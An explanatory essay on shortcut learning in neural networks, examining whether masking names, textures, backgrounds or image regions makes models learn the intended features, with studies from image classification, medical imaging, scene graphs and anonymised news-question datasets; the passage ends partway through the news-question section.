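# Shortcut learning in neural networks and whether masking names makes models learn relations

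## What a shortcut is and how masking names is supposed to remove it

Shortcut learning happens when a neural network gets answers right by relying on a cue that merely accompanies them, and then gets answers wrong when the cue no longer accompanies the right one. For example, suppose a network whose task is to report what a text states is given the false sentence "Johannes Vermeer painted the Mona Lisa" and asked who painted the picture according to the text. It should answer "Johannes Vermeer". But if it often saw Leonardo and the Mona Lisa together in training, it may answer "Leonardo" without using the sentence at all. This shortcut would go unnoticed if the sentence were "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa", because the answer would be correct.

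A common remedy is to mask the names. If the training text reads "PERSON1 painted WORK1", the network can't rely on what it has learned about Leonardo, so it should have to use the verb and the word order. But masking could fail, and understanding how requires a fairly exact idea of what a shortcut is and why training produces shortcuts.

### Shortcuts and the tests that expose them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule, or mapping from inputs to answers, that fits the training data and passes an in-distribution test but fails an out-of-distribution test. An in-distribution test uses fresh examples from the same source as the training data, as when a single collection is split at random into a training part and a test part. In an out-of-distribution test, the accompanying cues differ from those in training.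 If a rule fits the training data but fails the in-distribution test, the network has overfit. The intended rule passes both tests.

Their toy example uses pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars appear at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data equally well, because a network can classify by shape (the intended rule), by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A small fully connected network learned to use location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched the category.

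Animals also learn shortcuts. In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that the horse was reacting to small involuntary movements by the questioner. It got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as a property of the data and a shortcut as a model's reliance on one. It also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds do tend to appear near water, whereas a photographer's signature that appears only on waterbird pictures is an accident of sampling. The correlation between Leonardo and the Mona Lisa exists in the world, so collecting more accurate text about paintings would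 only strengthen it. This is one reason to alter the names instead.

Shortcuts have no agreed formal definition, as Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) point out in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. Some researchers require the link between the cue and the answer to be non-causal, while others require that small adversarial changes can disrupt it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a probabilistic definition: a part of the input is spurious if, during training, it carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but during deployment it does not. This excludes the star-and-moon pictures, where the network used location even though shape already determined the answer and location added no information. For names, the definition by tests is the most practical, because an experimenter can change a name and observe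 the effect.

The sharpest such test is a conflict test, in which the cue points to one answer and the intended evidence to another. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) uses one on robot-control models that take instructions in language. Training pairs task A with visual cue A and task B with visual cue B. In the test, the cues are swapped, so the instruction for A comes with the cue for B. The paper reports how often the robot attempts the task that the cue suggests, separately from how often it succeeds. The separate count is useful because a wrong answer can have many causes. If a model is given the Vermeer sentence and answers "Leonardo", it has probably used a fact stored in its weights, whereas the answer "Rembrandt" would have some other cause.

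### Why training favours the easy cue

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) showed that a network may not use the feature that predicts the label best, because its choice depends on both predictivity and availability. Predictivity is the probability that a feature alone gives the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

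To vary the two independently, the researchers built artificial data. Each example had two hidden numbers, a core feature and a potential shortcut, which they mixed into a vector of 100 numbers. The core feature gave the right label 90% of the time. They made the potential shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution to the vector. They then compared how much each network relied on the shortcut with how much the statistically optimal classifier for the same data did, so that they counted only reliance beyond the optimal level as excessive.

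When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the available one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was the worse predictor. For example, the bias appeared when the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong in the input as the other feature. Deeper networks were more biased, and networks with linear units were less biased than those with the usual nonlinear units.

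Why should nonlinearity matter? Hermann and colleagues answer with the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a very wide network as a fixed set of basic functions which training adds together. For a two-layer linear network on their data, only one basic function counts. Rescaling a feature then multiplies the learned function by a constant and leaves its shape alone. For a network of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on and set negative ones to zero, two basic functions count, and rescaling a feature changes the mixture. The direction of the resulting bias is the sign of

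(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂),

where a is a feature's availability and μ rises with its predictivity. A positive sign means a bias towards the more available feature. If the two features are equally predictive the expression can't be negative. If the more available feature is the less predictive one, it still wins as long as its product aμ is the larger. The derivation does assume a small spread within each class and uses a polynomial approximation to the ReLU kernel.

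The assumption of small spread turns out to matter. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks on data that fall into clusters of unequal size, as they do when, say, 95% of the waterbirds in a collection appear in front of water. In the simplest case the trained network gives cluster k a weight of size

π‖μ‖ / (s + π‖μ‖²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ‖ the distance of its centre from zero, and s the average variance within clusters. If s is zero, π cancels out and size has no effect. If s is not zero, bigger clusters get more weight. So linear networks are not immune, and a cue can win by being common as well as by being easy to extract.

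None of these experiments involved text, and their bearing on names is by analogy. I find the analogy fairly persuasive all the same

A name is a short fixed string in a predictable place, while the relation is spread over the verb, the word order and the roles of several words. Language models also store a separate learned vector for each token, and *Names Don't Matter* (Işık and Li, 2026) argues that these vectors build name-dependent biases into the model. The survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) uses the term "lexical bias" for reliance on words that often occur with a particular label.

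### What stays the same when the names change

The thing the network should use instead is relational structure: how the entities in an input stand to one another, whoever they are. Renaming makes this exact. Let π be a consistent renaming, a one-to-one map that gives every mention of an entity the same new name and never gives two entities the same one. Let f(x) be the answer to input x. If the answer is a label, such as "painter and picture", a rule that depends only on relational structure satisfies

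f(π(x)) = f(x).

If the answer is itself one of the entities, it has to move along with them:

f(π(x)) = π(f(x)).

If π swaps Leonardo and Vermeer, the label for the Mona Lisa sentence should stay the same, but the answer to "who painted it, according to the text?" should change from Leonardo to Vermeer.

The idea comes from logic. *What are Logical Notions?* (Tarski, 1986) defines a notion as logical if it is invariant under every one-to-one transformation of the whole domain. A relation is invariant under a transformation if two things stand in it exactly when their images do. "Painted" is not logical in this sense, since exchanging Leonardo and Vermeer makes the true statement that Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa false. The equations above therefore can't hold for the question of who painted the Mona Lisa, but they do hold for the question of what a given text states about it, which is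 the question a model is asked when names are masked.

Only some of the names in the input can be changed. Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, write a fact as a triple (h, r, t) of head entity, relation and tail entity. A renaming σ turns it into (σ(h), r, σ(t)), which leaves the relation unchanged. Işık and Li likewise divide the vocabulary into interchangeable symbols and symbols with a fixed meaning. According to *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), swapping identifiers throughout a whole program leaves its behaviour unchanged, but swapping them in a fragment may change it if some of the names are defined elsewhere.

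Işık and Li designed a network that satisfies the second equation by construction. Ordinary networks are not guaranteed to satisfy it, although for some symbol tasks there is a theorem about when training generalizes to symbols the network did not see in training. The equations are also a weak requirement. The rule "answer with the first entity mentioned" satisfies f(π(x)) = π(f(x)), but it wrongly names the Mona Lisa as the painter when the sentence begins with the painting.

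### Four ways to hide a name

The example needs a second person to show how the methods differ: "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa, and Francis I later owned it." The table adapts a comparison from *Privacy Guarantees for De-identifying Text Transformations* (Adelani, Davody and colleagues, 2020), a paper on protecting the people named in dialogue transcripts.

| Method | Result | What it destroys | What it keeps |
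|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | XXX painted XXX, and XXX later owned it | Identity, type, and which mentions belong together | The other words and their order |
| Type tags | PERSON painted WORK, and PERSON later owned it | Identity, and the difference between the two people | The kind of thing each name stood for |
| Consistent placeholders | PERSON1 painted WORK1, and PERSON2 later owned it | Everything a reader knows about the entities from elsewhere | Type, and who is who within the text |
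| Name swap | Johannes Vermeer painted the Mona Lisa, and Francis I later owned it | The agreement between text and world | Natural text, with names that still call up associations |

Redaction and type tags give different entities the same name, so they are not renamings in the sense of π, and "who painted it?" no longer has an unambiguous answer. A type tag still gives a coarse category, though *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024) notes that the catch-all tag MISC amounts to redaction. Consistent placeholders are the natural choice for preserving relations. A name swap leaves the shortcut available but makes it lead to the wrong answer, so it is suited to conflict tests, for instance of programs that extract relations from sentences.

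### The argument for masking and what it takes for granted

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, trained language models on text with consistent placeholders, on the reasoning that most factual statements hang on a name. Spelled out, the case for masking runs roughly like this:

1. In the original data the name helps to predict the answer, and it is easy to extract, so training tends to produce a rule that uses it.
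2. Placeholders start afresh in each document. PERSON1 is Leonardo in one text and a footballer in the next, so the placeholder alone says nothing about the answer.
3. A rule that goes by the identity of the placeholder therefore no longer reduces the training error.
4. What still varies with the answer is the rest of the text: the verb, the word order, and where each placeholder recurs.
5. A network that reduces its error must be using these, and so it learns the relation.

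Step 2 needs some care. If the names are numbered in order of appearance, PERSON1 is always the first person mentioned, so a model can use the number as a cue to position. Numbering them at random avoids this. Step 5 is a larger leap. It relies on elimination, so its conclusion may be wrong if any other explanation has been left out. It rests on four assumptions, each of which should be checked in any experiment with masked names.

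Masking a cue requires locating it, and software can miss some cues even when they are names in text. Cohen and colleagues estimate from 50 documents that their software found about 87% of the names. It also gave "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders, although the method depends on using the same placeholder for the same person. In a photograph, the cue may not be a separate element that can be replaced.

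Even when a name is perfectly hidden, a model may use another cue in its place. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from the names of all-women colleges. In text, a description can identify a person as surely as a name does, and pronouns reveal gender. Models also use the words that a question shares with a passage, and consistent placeholders preserve that overlap.

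Masking names can also remove evidence needed to answer a question. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a question asking which country in Europe has the most Nobel laureates in science. With "Europe" masked, the question has no answer, and the model produced an invented placeholder. A drop in accuracy here would not show that the model had been using a shortcut, since the name was part of the evidence.

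Finally, what a model learns from masked text may not carry over to text that contains names. Adelani and colleagues trained the language model BERT to recognise what users wanted from masked requests to a voice assistant, then tested it on unmasked requests. On one dataset, accuracy was 98.0% without masking, 54.1% after training with type tags, and 97.4% after training with other real names in place of the originals. Training on tags that never occur in ordinary text can evidently make ordinary text unfamiliar to the model. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by also masking the input when the model is used and restoring the names in the output, but their model therefore only ever reads placeholders.

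## Image models that use texture, background and object labels

Photographs rarely contain names, so image models use other shortcuts. A network can identify a cat by its fur, a fish by the water around it, or a lung disease by the hospital that took the X-ray. To remove these cues, researchers have repainted surfaces, swapped backgrounds and blacked out whole regions. Names become a shortcut again when the task is to state how two objects in a picture are related, because a network that has recognised a man and a horse can guess "riding" from those labels alone.

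### Texture against shape

In the 2010s, many researchers thought that convolutional networks, the standard image models of the time, combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with images whose shape and texture conflict. The best-known image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

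They made such images by style transfer, which keeps the outlines of one picture but repaints it with the surface patterns of another. They combined 160 photographs of objects on a white background with 48 pictures of textures, in 16 everyday categories, to produce 1,280 images. They used only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, so a network's answer to a combined image could not be due to failing to recognise one of the original pictures. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons, with instructions that mentioned neither shape nor texture. The networks had learned from ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

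When images combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin, people chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either one. This share, often called shape bias, was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, so these networks' answers matched the texture more often than the shape.

The same study also used black silhouettes and edge drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. But the networks had been trained only on photographs, so they might have scored low because the images were unfamiliar. This is less of a problem with the conflict images, which contain natural-looking surfaces. However, shape bias, which is measured on the conflict images, leaves out every answer that matched neither cue, and both people and networks gave a substantial number of those. A network could therefore have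 a high shape bias while recognising few shapes.

To remove the shortcut, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which each photograph has the style of a painting chosen at random from a set of 79,434. Fur texture no longer indicates a cat in these pictures, but the cat's outline mostly remains. Among the ways of hiding a name, this is closest to a random name swap, because the pictures still contain texture but it carries almost no information about the answer. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% when trained on the original ImageNet.

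Geirhos and colleagues used BagNets, networks that can combine information only within small square patches, to test whether the network had learned shape or just another local cue. They trained and tested each network on the same kind of picture. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the right category is among the network's five best guesses.

| Network | Ordinary photographs | Repainted photographs |
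|---|---|---|
| BagNet, patches of 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet, patches of 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, patches of 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50, no such limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |

Tiny patches are nearly enough to classify ordinary photographs but almost useless for repainted ones, so the repainting did destroy fine texture. On repainted images, the model limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels scored 48.9% and the full ResNet-50 scored 79.0%, which shows that ResNet-50 gained a lot from combining information over longer distances. Still, 48.9% is high for a choice among 1,000 categories, and a patch that size might show an eye or part of a wheel but is too small to show the outline of most objects. A model can therefore classify many repainted images without seeing the whole outline.

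The 81% could be an artefact, because the network was trained on repainted pictures and the conflict images also look repainted. Geirhos and colleagues used a different style-transfer method for each, which reduces this concern. Stronger evidence against it is that the network also handled noise, altered contrast and several other distortions that were not in its training data better than an ordinarily trained network did, although it did not do better with blurring.

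The network trained only on repainted pictures was less accurate on ordinary photographs. Its first guess was right 60.2% of the time, against 76.1% for a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way. A network trained on both kinds of picture, and then briefly on ordinary ones alone, reached 76.7%. It also scored 75.1 on a standard object detection benchmark, against 70.7 for the usual ResNet-50. The 81% shape bias applies to the network trained only on repainted pictures, not to this mixed one.

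The network trained on ordinary pictures fell to 16.4% top-5 accuracy on repainted ones, whereas the network trained on repainted pictures reached 82.6% on ordinary ones. Adelani and colleagues' results on voice-assistant requests were similar. Training with substitute real names carried over to ordinary text, but training with type tags did not. In both cases, the successful method randomised the cue and kept the input looking roughly natural.

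### Preferring shape and being able to use it

Eight years later, networks still have trouble with outlines. Biyu J. He of New York University led a study that appeared in *iScience* on 17 September 2026 (Voss, *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, 2026). Mugihiko Kato, He and their colleagues altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks, which varied widely in design and training, according to the Swiss newspaper *Südostschweiz* (*KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, 2026).

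Some of the images were solid black silhouettes, which preserve only the outline. Others showed a pattern such as fur with no recognisable contour. A third set was filled with many small copies of the object, which kept its inner details but removed its large outline. No network matched the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. When recognition depended on the silhouette alone, the networks did worse than the people. According to Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle*, AI mistook some altered images for crossword puzzles.

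The comparison included so many networks that the weakness is very unlikely to be specific to ResNet-50 or to convolutional networks. However, silhouettes are less familiar to networks trained mainly on photographs than to people, who have seen shadows, road signs and drawings all their lives. This problem led Geirhos and colleagues to prefer conflict images. The result is therefore strong evidence that current networks can't recognise silhouettes as people can, but weaker evidence about which cues they use on ordinary photographs.

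Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, showed 50 people and 1,038 networks black-and-white images of objects from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels, with the outlines broken into many fragments. Recognising the objects requires joining the fragments into a whole. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the networks did barely better than chance, and that only those trained on very large datasets began to approach human accuracy.

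*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in May 2026, shows most clearly the difference between preferring shape and being able to use it. The study tested five top-performing networks on conflict images built from computer models of objects. When the images contained only the object's outer contour, with no shading, the networks identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. By the 2018 measure, that is a shape bias of about 56%, well above ResNet-50's 22%, though the images differ too much for a strict comparison.

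People named the shape correctly in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%. Their task was easier because the researchers told them which of the two to name, whereas for the networks the researchers measured the probability assigned to each. But even if both shape and texture answers count as correct for the networks, their total of about 61% is far below 87%. A network can therefore lean slightly towards shape and still recognise it poorly. A change in shape bias is not enough to show that a mask has taught the intended feature without a test in which shape is the only cue.

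### Swapped backgrounds

Unlike texture, the background is not part of the object and is easier to separate from it. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and fish. They then cut objects out of their pictures and placed them on other backgrounds. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on four of the resulting test sets, first when trained on all of ImageNet and then when trained only on pictures from the nine classes. Random guessing would give 11%.

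| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object covered with pieces of the background | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a background from another picture of its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |

The two networks perform almost equally well on unaltered pictures, so an ordinary test would not reveal that the network trained on nine classes can often identify the class when the object is not visible. Xiao and colleagues investigated whether ImageNet's finer categories or greater number of pictures explain the difference between the networks, and found no evidence for either.

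The third row of the table is a control, because cutting out an object and pasting it elsewhere leaves jagged edges and odd lighting. These lower the accuracy of the network trained on nine classes by 6.4 points even when the new background suits the object. The effect of the background is therefore the difference between the last two rows, which Xiao and colleagues call the background gap. It is 14.3 points for this network and 6.0 for the network trained on all of ImageNet. Comparing the unaltered pictures with the random backgrounds would give 20.7 points for the first network, which includes the loss from cutting and pasting. Across all the networks they tested, the background gap ranged from 6 to 22 points, and more accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps.

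Whatever fills the masked part of an image is itself new to the network, and few masking experiments control for this well. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) does so by placing cut-out objects on plain black, plain white and random noise in which coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones, as in natural images. If a network's accuracy varied much between these backgrounds, the filling would be responsible for part of the effect of masking.

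Masking an object can also leave clues to its identity. In one of Xiao and colleagues' test sets, the object is blacked out but its outline remains, so a network might still recognise it from its shape. They therefore made other versions that cover the whole rectangle around the object with black or with pieces of the surrounding background. Networks trained on any of these object-free pictures reached roughly 40 to 50% accuracy, so the outline cannot account for most of the result.

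If a network classifies images accurately from backgrounds alone, the backgrounds contain information about the class. Showing that the network follows the background over the object requires images in which the two conflict. Xiao and colleagues searched for the background most likely to mislead the network for each object. For 87.5% of objects, they found one that made the network give the background's class. The most effective insect backgrounds made it label up to 52% of other objects as insects.

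They also estimated that networks need the background to classify about 35% of pictures correctly. This number may be too high, because they tested how a network classifies the object alone by placing it on a random background. That background may suggest a different class, so the network could have misclassified some of these pictures because the new background misled it, even though it didn't need the original one.

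In a countermeasure similar to Stylized-ImageNet, Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the class. On pictures with no object, its accuracy dropped to about 15%, close to guessing. On random backgrounds, it was 17.3 points more accurate than an ordinarily trained network. The gap was 22.3 points in a stricter conflict test, which put every object of one class in front of the background of one particular other class. The network's accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across all the test sets that contained the right object.

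This is good evidence that the network stopped using backgrounds and relied on what was inside the outline. It was less accurate on unaltered pictures, as expected, since fish are more common in water and the network no longer used that information. The experiment does not show which features inside the outline the network used. A cat cut out and pasted onto a beach keeps its fur, so a network could pass every background test and still classify by texture.

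### Blacked-out lungs and traces of the camera

In medical images, the cue may be the equipment or the collection that an image comes from. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays. They often took the COVID images from one new collection and the other images from older ones. A network could then get the diagnosis right by recognising the collection.

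Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested whether classifiers could perform well without most of the evidence of disease. They blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which removed most of the lungs, and trained classifiers on what remained. The results were similar to those with complete images. Lettering, borders, exposure and the patient's position can all differ between collections, and any of these might have been enough to identify which collection an X-ray came from.

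This shows that the edge of the image is enough for a high score, not that a network given the whole X-ray ignores the lungs. But because a network could get the high score without using the lungs, the score is not evidence that it detects COVID-19. Maguolo and Nanni also found it hard to design a fair test. The obvious test uses images from collections that the network was not trained on, but this requires both healthy and ill patients from each collection.

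The opposite mask, which keeps the lungs and blacks out the rest, would remove lettering and borders but not exposure and sharpness, since these affect every pixel.

The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) reports the same problem in skin images. One model had learned to associate clinicians' pen marks on skin with malignant growths, and it gave 40% more false positives on images with marks. In another case, the images came from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic, which used cameras of different quality. The cancer clinic often placed a ruler in the picture to track a tumour's growth, so a model can use both the ruler and the camera to predict cancer. Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins University warns that such a model would go wrong on smartphone pictures, which have no ruler and come from another kind of camera.

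Researchers at Johns Hopkins and the US Food and Drug Administration built G-AUDIT, a tool that searches a dataset for such cues before anyone trains a model on it. The name refers to an attribute's utility and detectability, which roughly match what Hermann and colleagues call predictivity and availability. In a set of medical images, the tool rated image height, image width and year of collection as the riskiest attributes.

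None of these three attributes occupies a region of the picture, so the year 2017 or a better lens can't be painted over the way a ruler can. Scaling all images to the same size would hide their original width but leave differences in sharpness and proportion. Collecting images of both healthy and ill patients from each camera and each year does help. A flagged attribute is only one that a model might use. To learn whether a given model does, one still has to alter the attribute and see whether the diagnosis changes.

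### Masking the region a model already relies on

So far someone had to suspect the cue before removing it. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, let the trained network indicate the region instead. Their method has these steps:

1. Train a network in the usual way.
2. For each training picture, compute a heat map that estimates how much each region contributed to the network's answer.
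3. Cover the regions with the highest values.
4. Train the network for one more pass through the data, using the covered pictures.

Suppose the task is to sort handwritten digits into low and high, and nearly all pictures of low digits have a small coloured square in one corner. A network will quickly learn to use the square. The heat map is then brightest in that corner, so the mask removes the square. During the extra pass, the network can reduce its error only by using the digit. Nobody needs to know that the square exists or label the pictures that have one.

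Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tried this on digits with an added cue of this kind, on celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender, on Xiao and colleagues' nine classes, and on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They found it effective against the spurious cues in these datasets. The most informative results are for groups in which cue and label disagree, such as waterbirds on land, because a network that still relied on the background would fail there.

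However, the method cannot distinguish a spurious cue from the intended one. If a network already recognises birds by their shape, the heat map highlights the bird, the mask covers it, and the extra pass rewards the network for using the water. Masking can therefore create shortcuts as well as remove them. The method pushes a network to use more than one feature, which helps if the first one it found was wrong.

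Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also describe a more cautious use of the method, which keeps both the original and the retrained network and gives no answer when they disagree. For a waterbird on land, one network might rely on the background and the other on the bird, and their disagreement would reveal the conflict even if nobody knew which was right. But the method depends on the heat map, which can only highlight places in an image, so it would not find a shortcut such as camera quality.

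### Predicting a relation from two object labels

In the experiments above, the intended feature was a property of one object. The closest parallel to masking names is a task in which a network has to find a relation between two objects. Visual Genome contains about 108,000 photographs in which people have marked objects and the relations between them, such as "man riding horse" or "cup on table". A scene graph lists these relations for one picture, and models that produce scene graphs should determine the relations from the picture.

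Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Motifs*, showed how little a model needs the picture for this. Their frequency baseline does no more than count. For each pair of labels, a subject s and an object o, it estimates the probability of the relation r as

p(r | s, o) = n(s, r, o) / n(s, o),

where n(s, r, o) is how often the training data contain that exact combination and n(s, o) is how often they contain the pair. It then predicts the most frequent relation. As an invented example, suppose the training data have 100 pairs of a man and a horse, of which 70 have the label "riding", 20 "beside" and 10 "feeding". The baseline answers "riding" for every man and horse. It is right in 70% of similar pictures, and wrong whenever the man stands on the ground with a carrot.

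On average, this baseline beat the best earlier models by 3.6% in relative terms. To test relation prediction alone, researchers give the models the correct objects and their positions. The usual measure is recall at 50, the share of the relations people recorded for a picture that appear among a model's 50 most confident guesses. On this test, a version of the baseline that considers only pairs of objects whose outlines overlap reached 60.6%. Zellers and colleagues' neural network, which also used the image and the other objects in it, reached 65.2%, a gain of 4.6 points over labels and overlap alone.

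Label frequencies are informative, since men near horses often ride them. But a model that relies only on these frequencies is using a shortcut, because it predicts the same relation for every picture of a man and a horse. The same shortcut exists in text, where a model can guess the relation from the two names in a sentence.

*Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training* (Tang, Niu and colleagues, 2020) corrects a network's predictions after training, without changing the training itself. The method runs the trained network twice on each picture, first normally and then with the visual features of the two objects replaced by an uninformative average. The labels and the rest of the picture stay the same. The second run gives counterfactual scores, which are the scores the network would produce for a man and a horse, for example, without information about their appearance. Subtracting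 these from the normal scores leaves what the objects' appearance contributed.

In this invented example, the network scores "riding" 3.8, "beside" 1.9 and "feeding" 1.0 for all three pictures when the objects are hidden, because the pictures have the same labels and, we assume, similar surroundings.

| Picture | Normal scores (riding / beside / feeding) | After subtraction | Answer before | Answer after |
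|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man holding out a carrot | 4.0 / 2.0 / 3.5 | 0.2 / 0.1 / 2.5 | Riding | Feeding |
| Man in the saddle | 6.5 / 1.2 / 0.8 | 2.7 / −0.7 / −0.2 | Riding | Riding |
| Man in the saddle, half hidden by a tree | 4.2 / 2.2 / 1.6 | 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.6 | Riding | Feeding |

In the first picture, "riding" was ahead only because of the labels, and subtraction corrects the mistake. In the second, the image itself supports "riding", so it stays ahead after subtraction. In the third, there is little to see, so the frequent relation is the best guess, but subtraction replaces it with whichever relation a small fluctuation happens to favour.

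Probability theory explains both effects. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, so subtracting them amounts to dividing the probabilities. Let v be the appearance of the two objects and c everything else, including the labels. By Bayes' theorem,

p(r | v, c) / p(r | c) = p(v | r, c) / p(v | c).

The denominator on the right is the same for every relation, so subtraction selects the relation that would make the visible evidence most probable, however rare that relation is. The original rule selects the most probable relation given all the available information. If its probabilities are accurate, no other rule can make fewer mistakes on pictures from the same source, so subtraction must reduce accuracy on them. The equation holds only if the second run returns p(r | c), which is doubtful for a network trained on almost no pictures with averaged-out objects.

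The results fit this account. When Tang and colleagues applied the method to the Neural Motifs network, overall recall at 50 fell from about two thirds to under a half. Mean recall, the average of the recall for each type of relation, rose from about 15% to about 25%. Overall recall depends mostly on a few very common relations such as "on" and "has", while mean recall gives "feeding" as much weight as "on".

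Guessing rare relations more often could also raise mean recall, so a higher score alone is poor evidence that the network's answers now depend on the relation in the picture. Better evidence comes from combinations of subject, relation and object that never occur in the training data, where label counts can't help. Recall at 50 on these combinations rose from about 11% to about 14%. So the network had learned a little about how relations look, but the labels had been overriding it.

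Tang and colleagues' mask does the reverse of a placeholder, since it hides the evidence and keeps the names to measure what the names contribute. Replacing the labels "man" and "horse" with neutral tokens would be closer to using placeholders, but it would achieve little as long as the network still received the visual features of the two objects. The pixels that show someone sitting in a saddle also show that the animal is a horse. In a written sentence, the name and the verb are separate words, so one can remove the name without changing the verb.

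## News questions with every name replaced by a number

In 2015, a team led by Karl Moritz Hermann at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford replaced the names in about 300,000 news articles with numbers. (This is not the Hermann of *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*.) The team wanted to train neural networks to answer questions about a text, and earlier collections of passages with questions had only hundreds of examples. The networks were tiny by today's standards, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. But other researchers later read through the questions and examined the inner workings of the networks, so the effect of the masking is unusually clear.

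### Turning news summaries into questions

In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) made questions from articles on the CNN and Daily Mail websites, which both add bullet points that summarise an article in new wording. They replaced one entity in a bullet point with a blank, X, and the missing entity was the answer. This gave 380,298 training questions from CNN and 879,450 from the Daily Mail. Each article had about 26 entities and roughly 800 words.

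A network could answer some of these questions without using the article. Two examples come from Daily Mail headlines: "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X" and "Could Saccharin help beat X?" A model that had learned only which words tend to follow one another in the Daily Mail would answer "cancer" both times, because the newspaper often writes about beating it.

To prevent this, Hermann and colleagues anonymised every item in three steps:

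1. Run coreference software, which finds the expressions that refer to the same entity, such as "Jeremy Clarkson" and "Clarkson".
2. Replace all of an entity's expressions with one marker, such as ent212.
3. Shuffle the markers every time the network loads the item, so that Clarkson is ent212 on one occasion and ent47 on another.

The third step keeps a marker from becoming Clarkson's new name. The table shows parts of one item from the Daily Mail.

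| | Original | Anonymised |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | The BBC producer allegedly struck by Jeremy Clarkson will not press charges … he had subjected producer Oisin Tymon … | the ent381 producer allegedly struck by ent212 will not press charges … he had subjected producer ent193 … |
| Question | Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says | producer X will not press charges against ent212, his lawyer says |
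| Answer | Oisin Tymon | ent193 |

Anyone who followed the story in 2015 could answer the original question from memory, but would need the passage to answer the anonymised one. Hermann and colleagues concluded that using the passage was the only strategy left, and that the task therefore "truly measures reading comprehension". The case for masking rests on this argument by elimination, but a network can answer their own example without working out who hit whom. The question contains "producer X", and only one marker in the passage comes directly after the word "producer", so the network can find the answer by matching those words.

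The scores contained a similar warning. The table gives accuracy on the test questions.

| Method | CNN | Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the most frequent marker in the article | 33.2% | 25.5% |
| Parse the sentences for who did what to whom | 40.2% | 35.5% |
| Choose the marker with the question's words nearest to it | 50.9% | 55.5% |
| Deep LSTM Reader, which reads question and article as one long sequence | 57.0% | 62.2% |
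| Attentive Reader, which gives more weight to relevant words in the article | 63.0% | 69.0% |
| Impatient Reader, which does so again after each word of the question | 63.8% | 68.0% |

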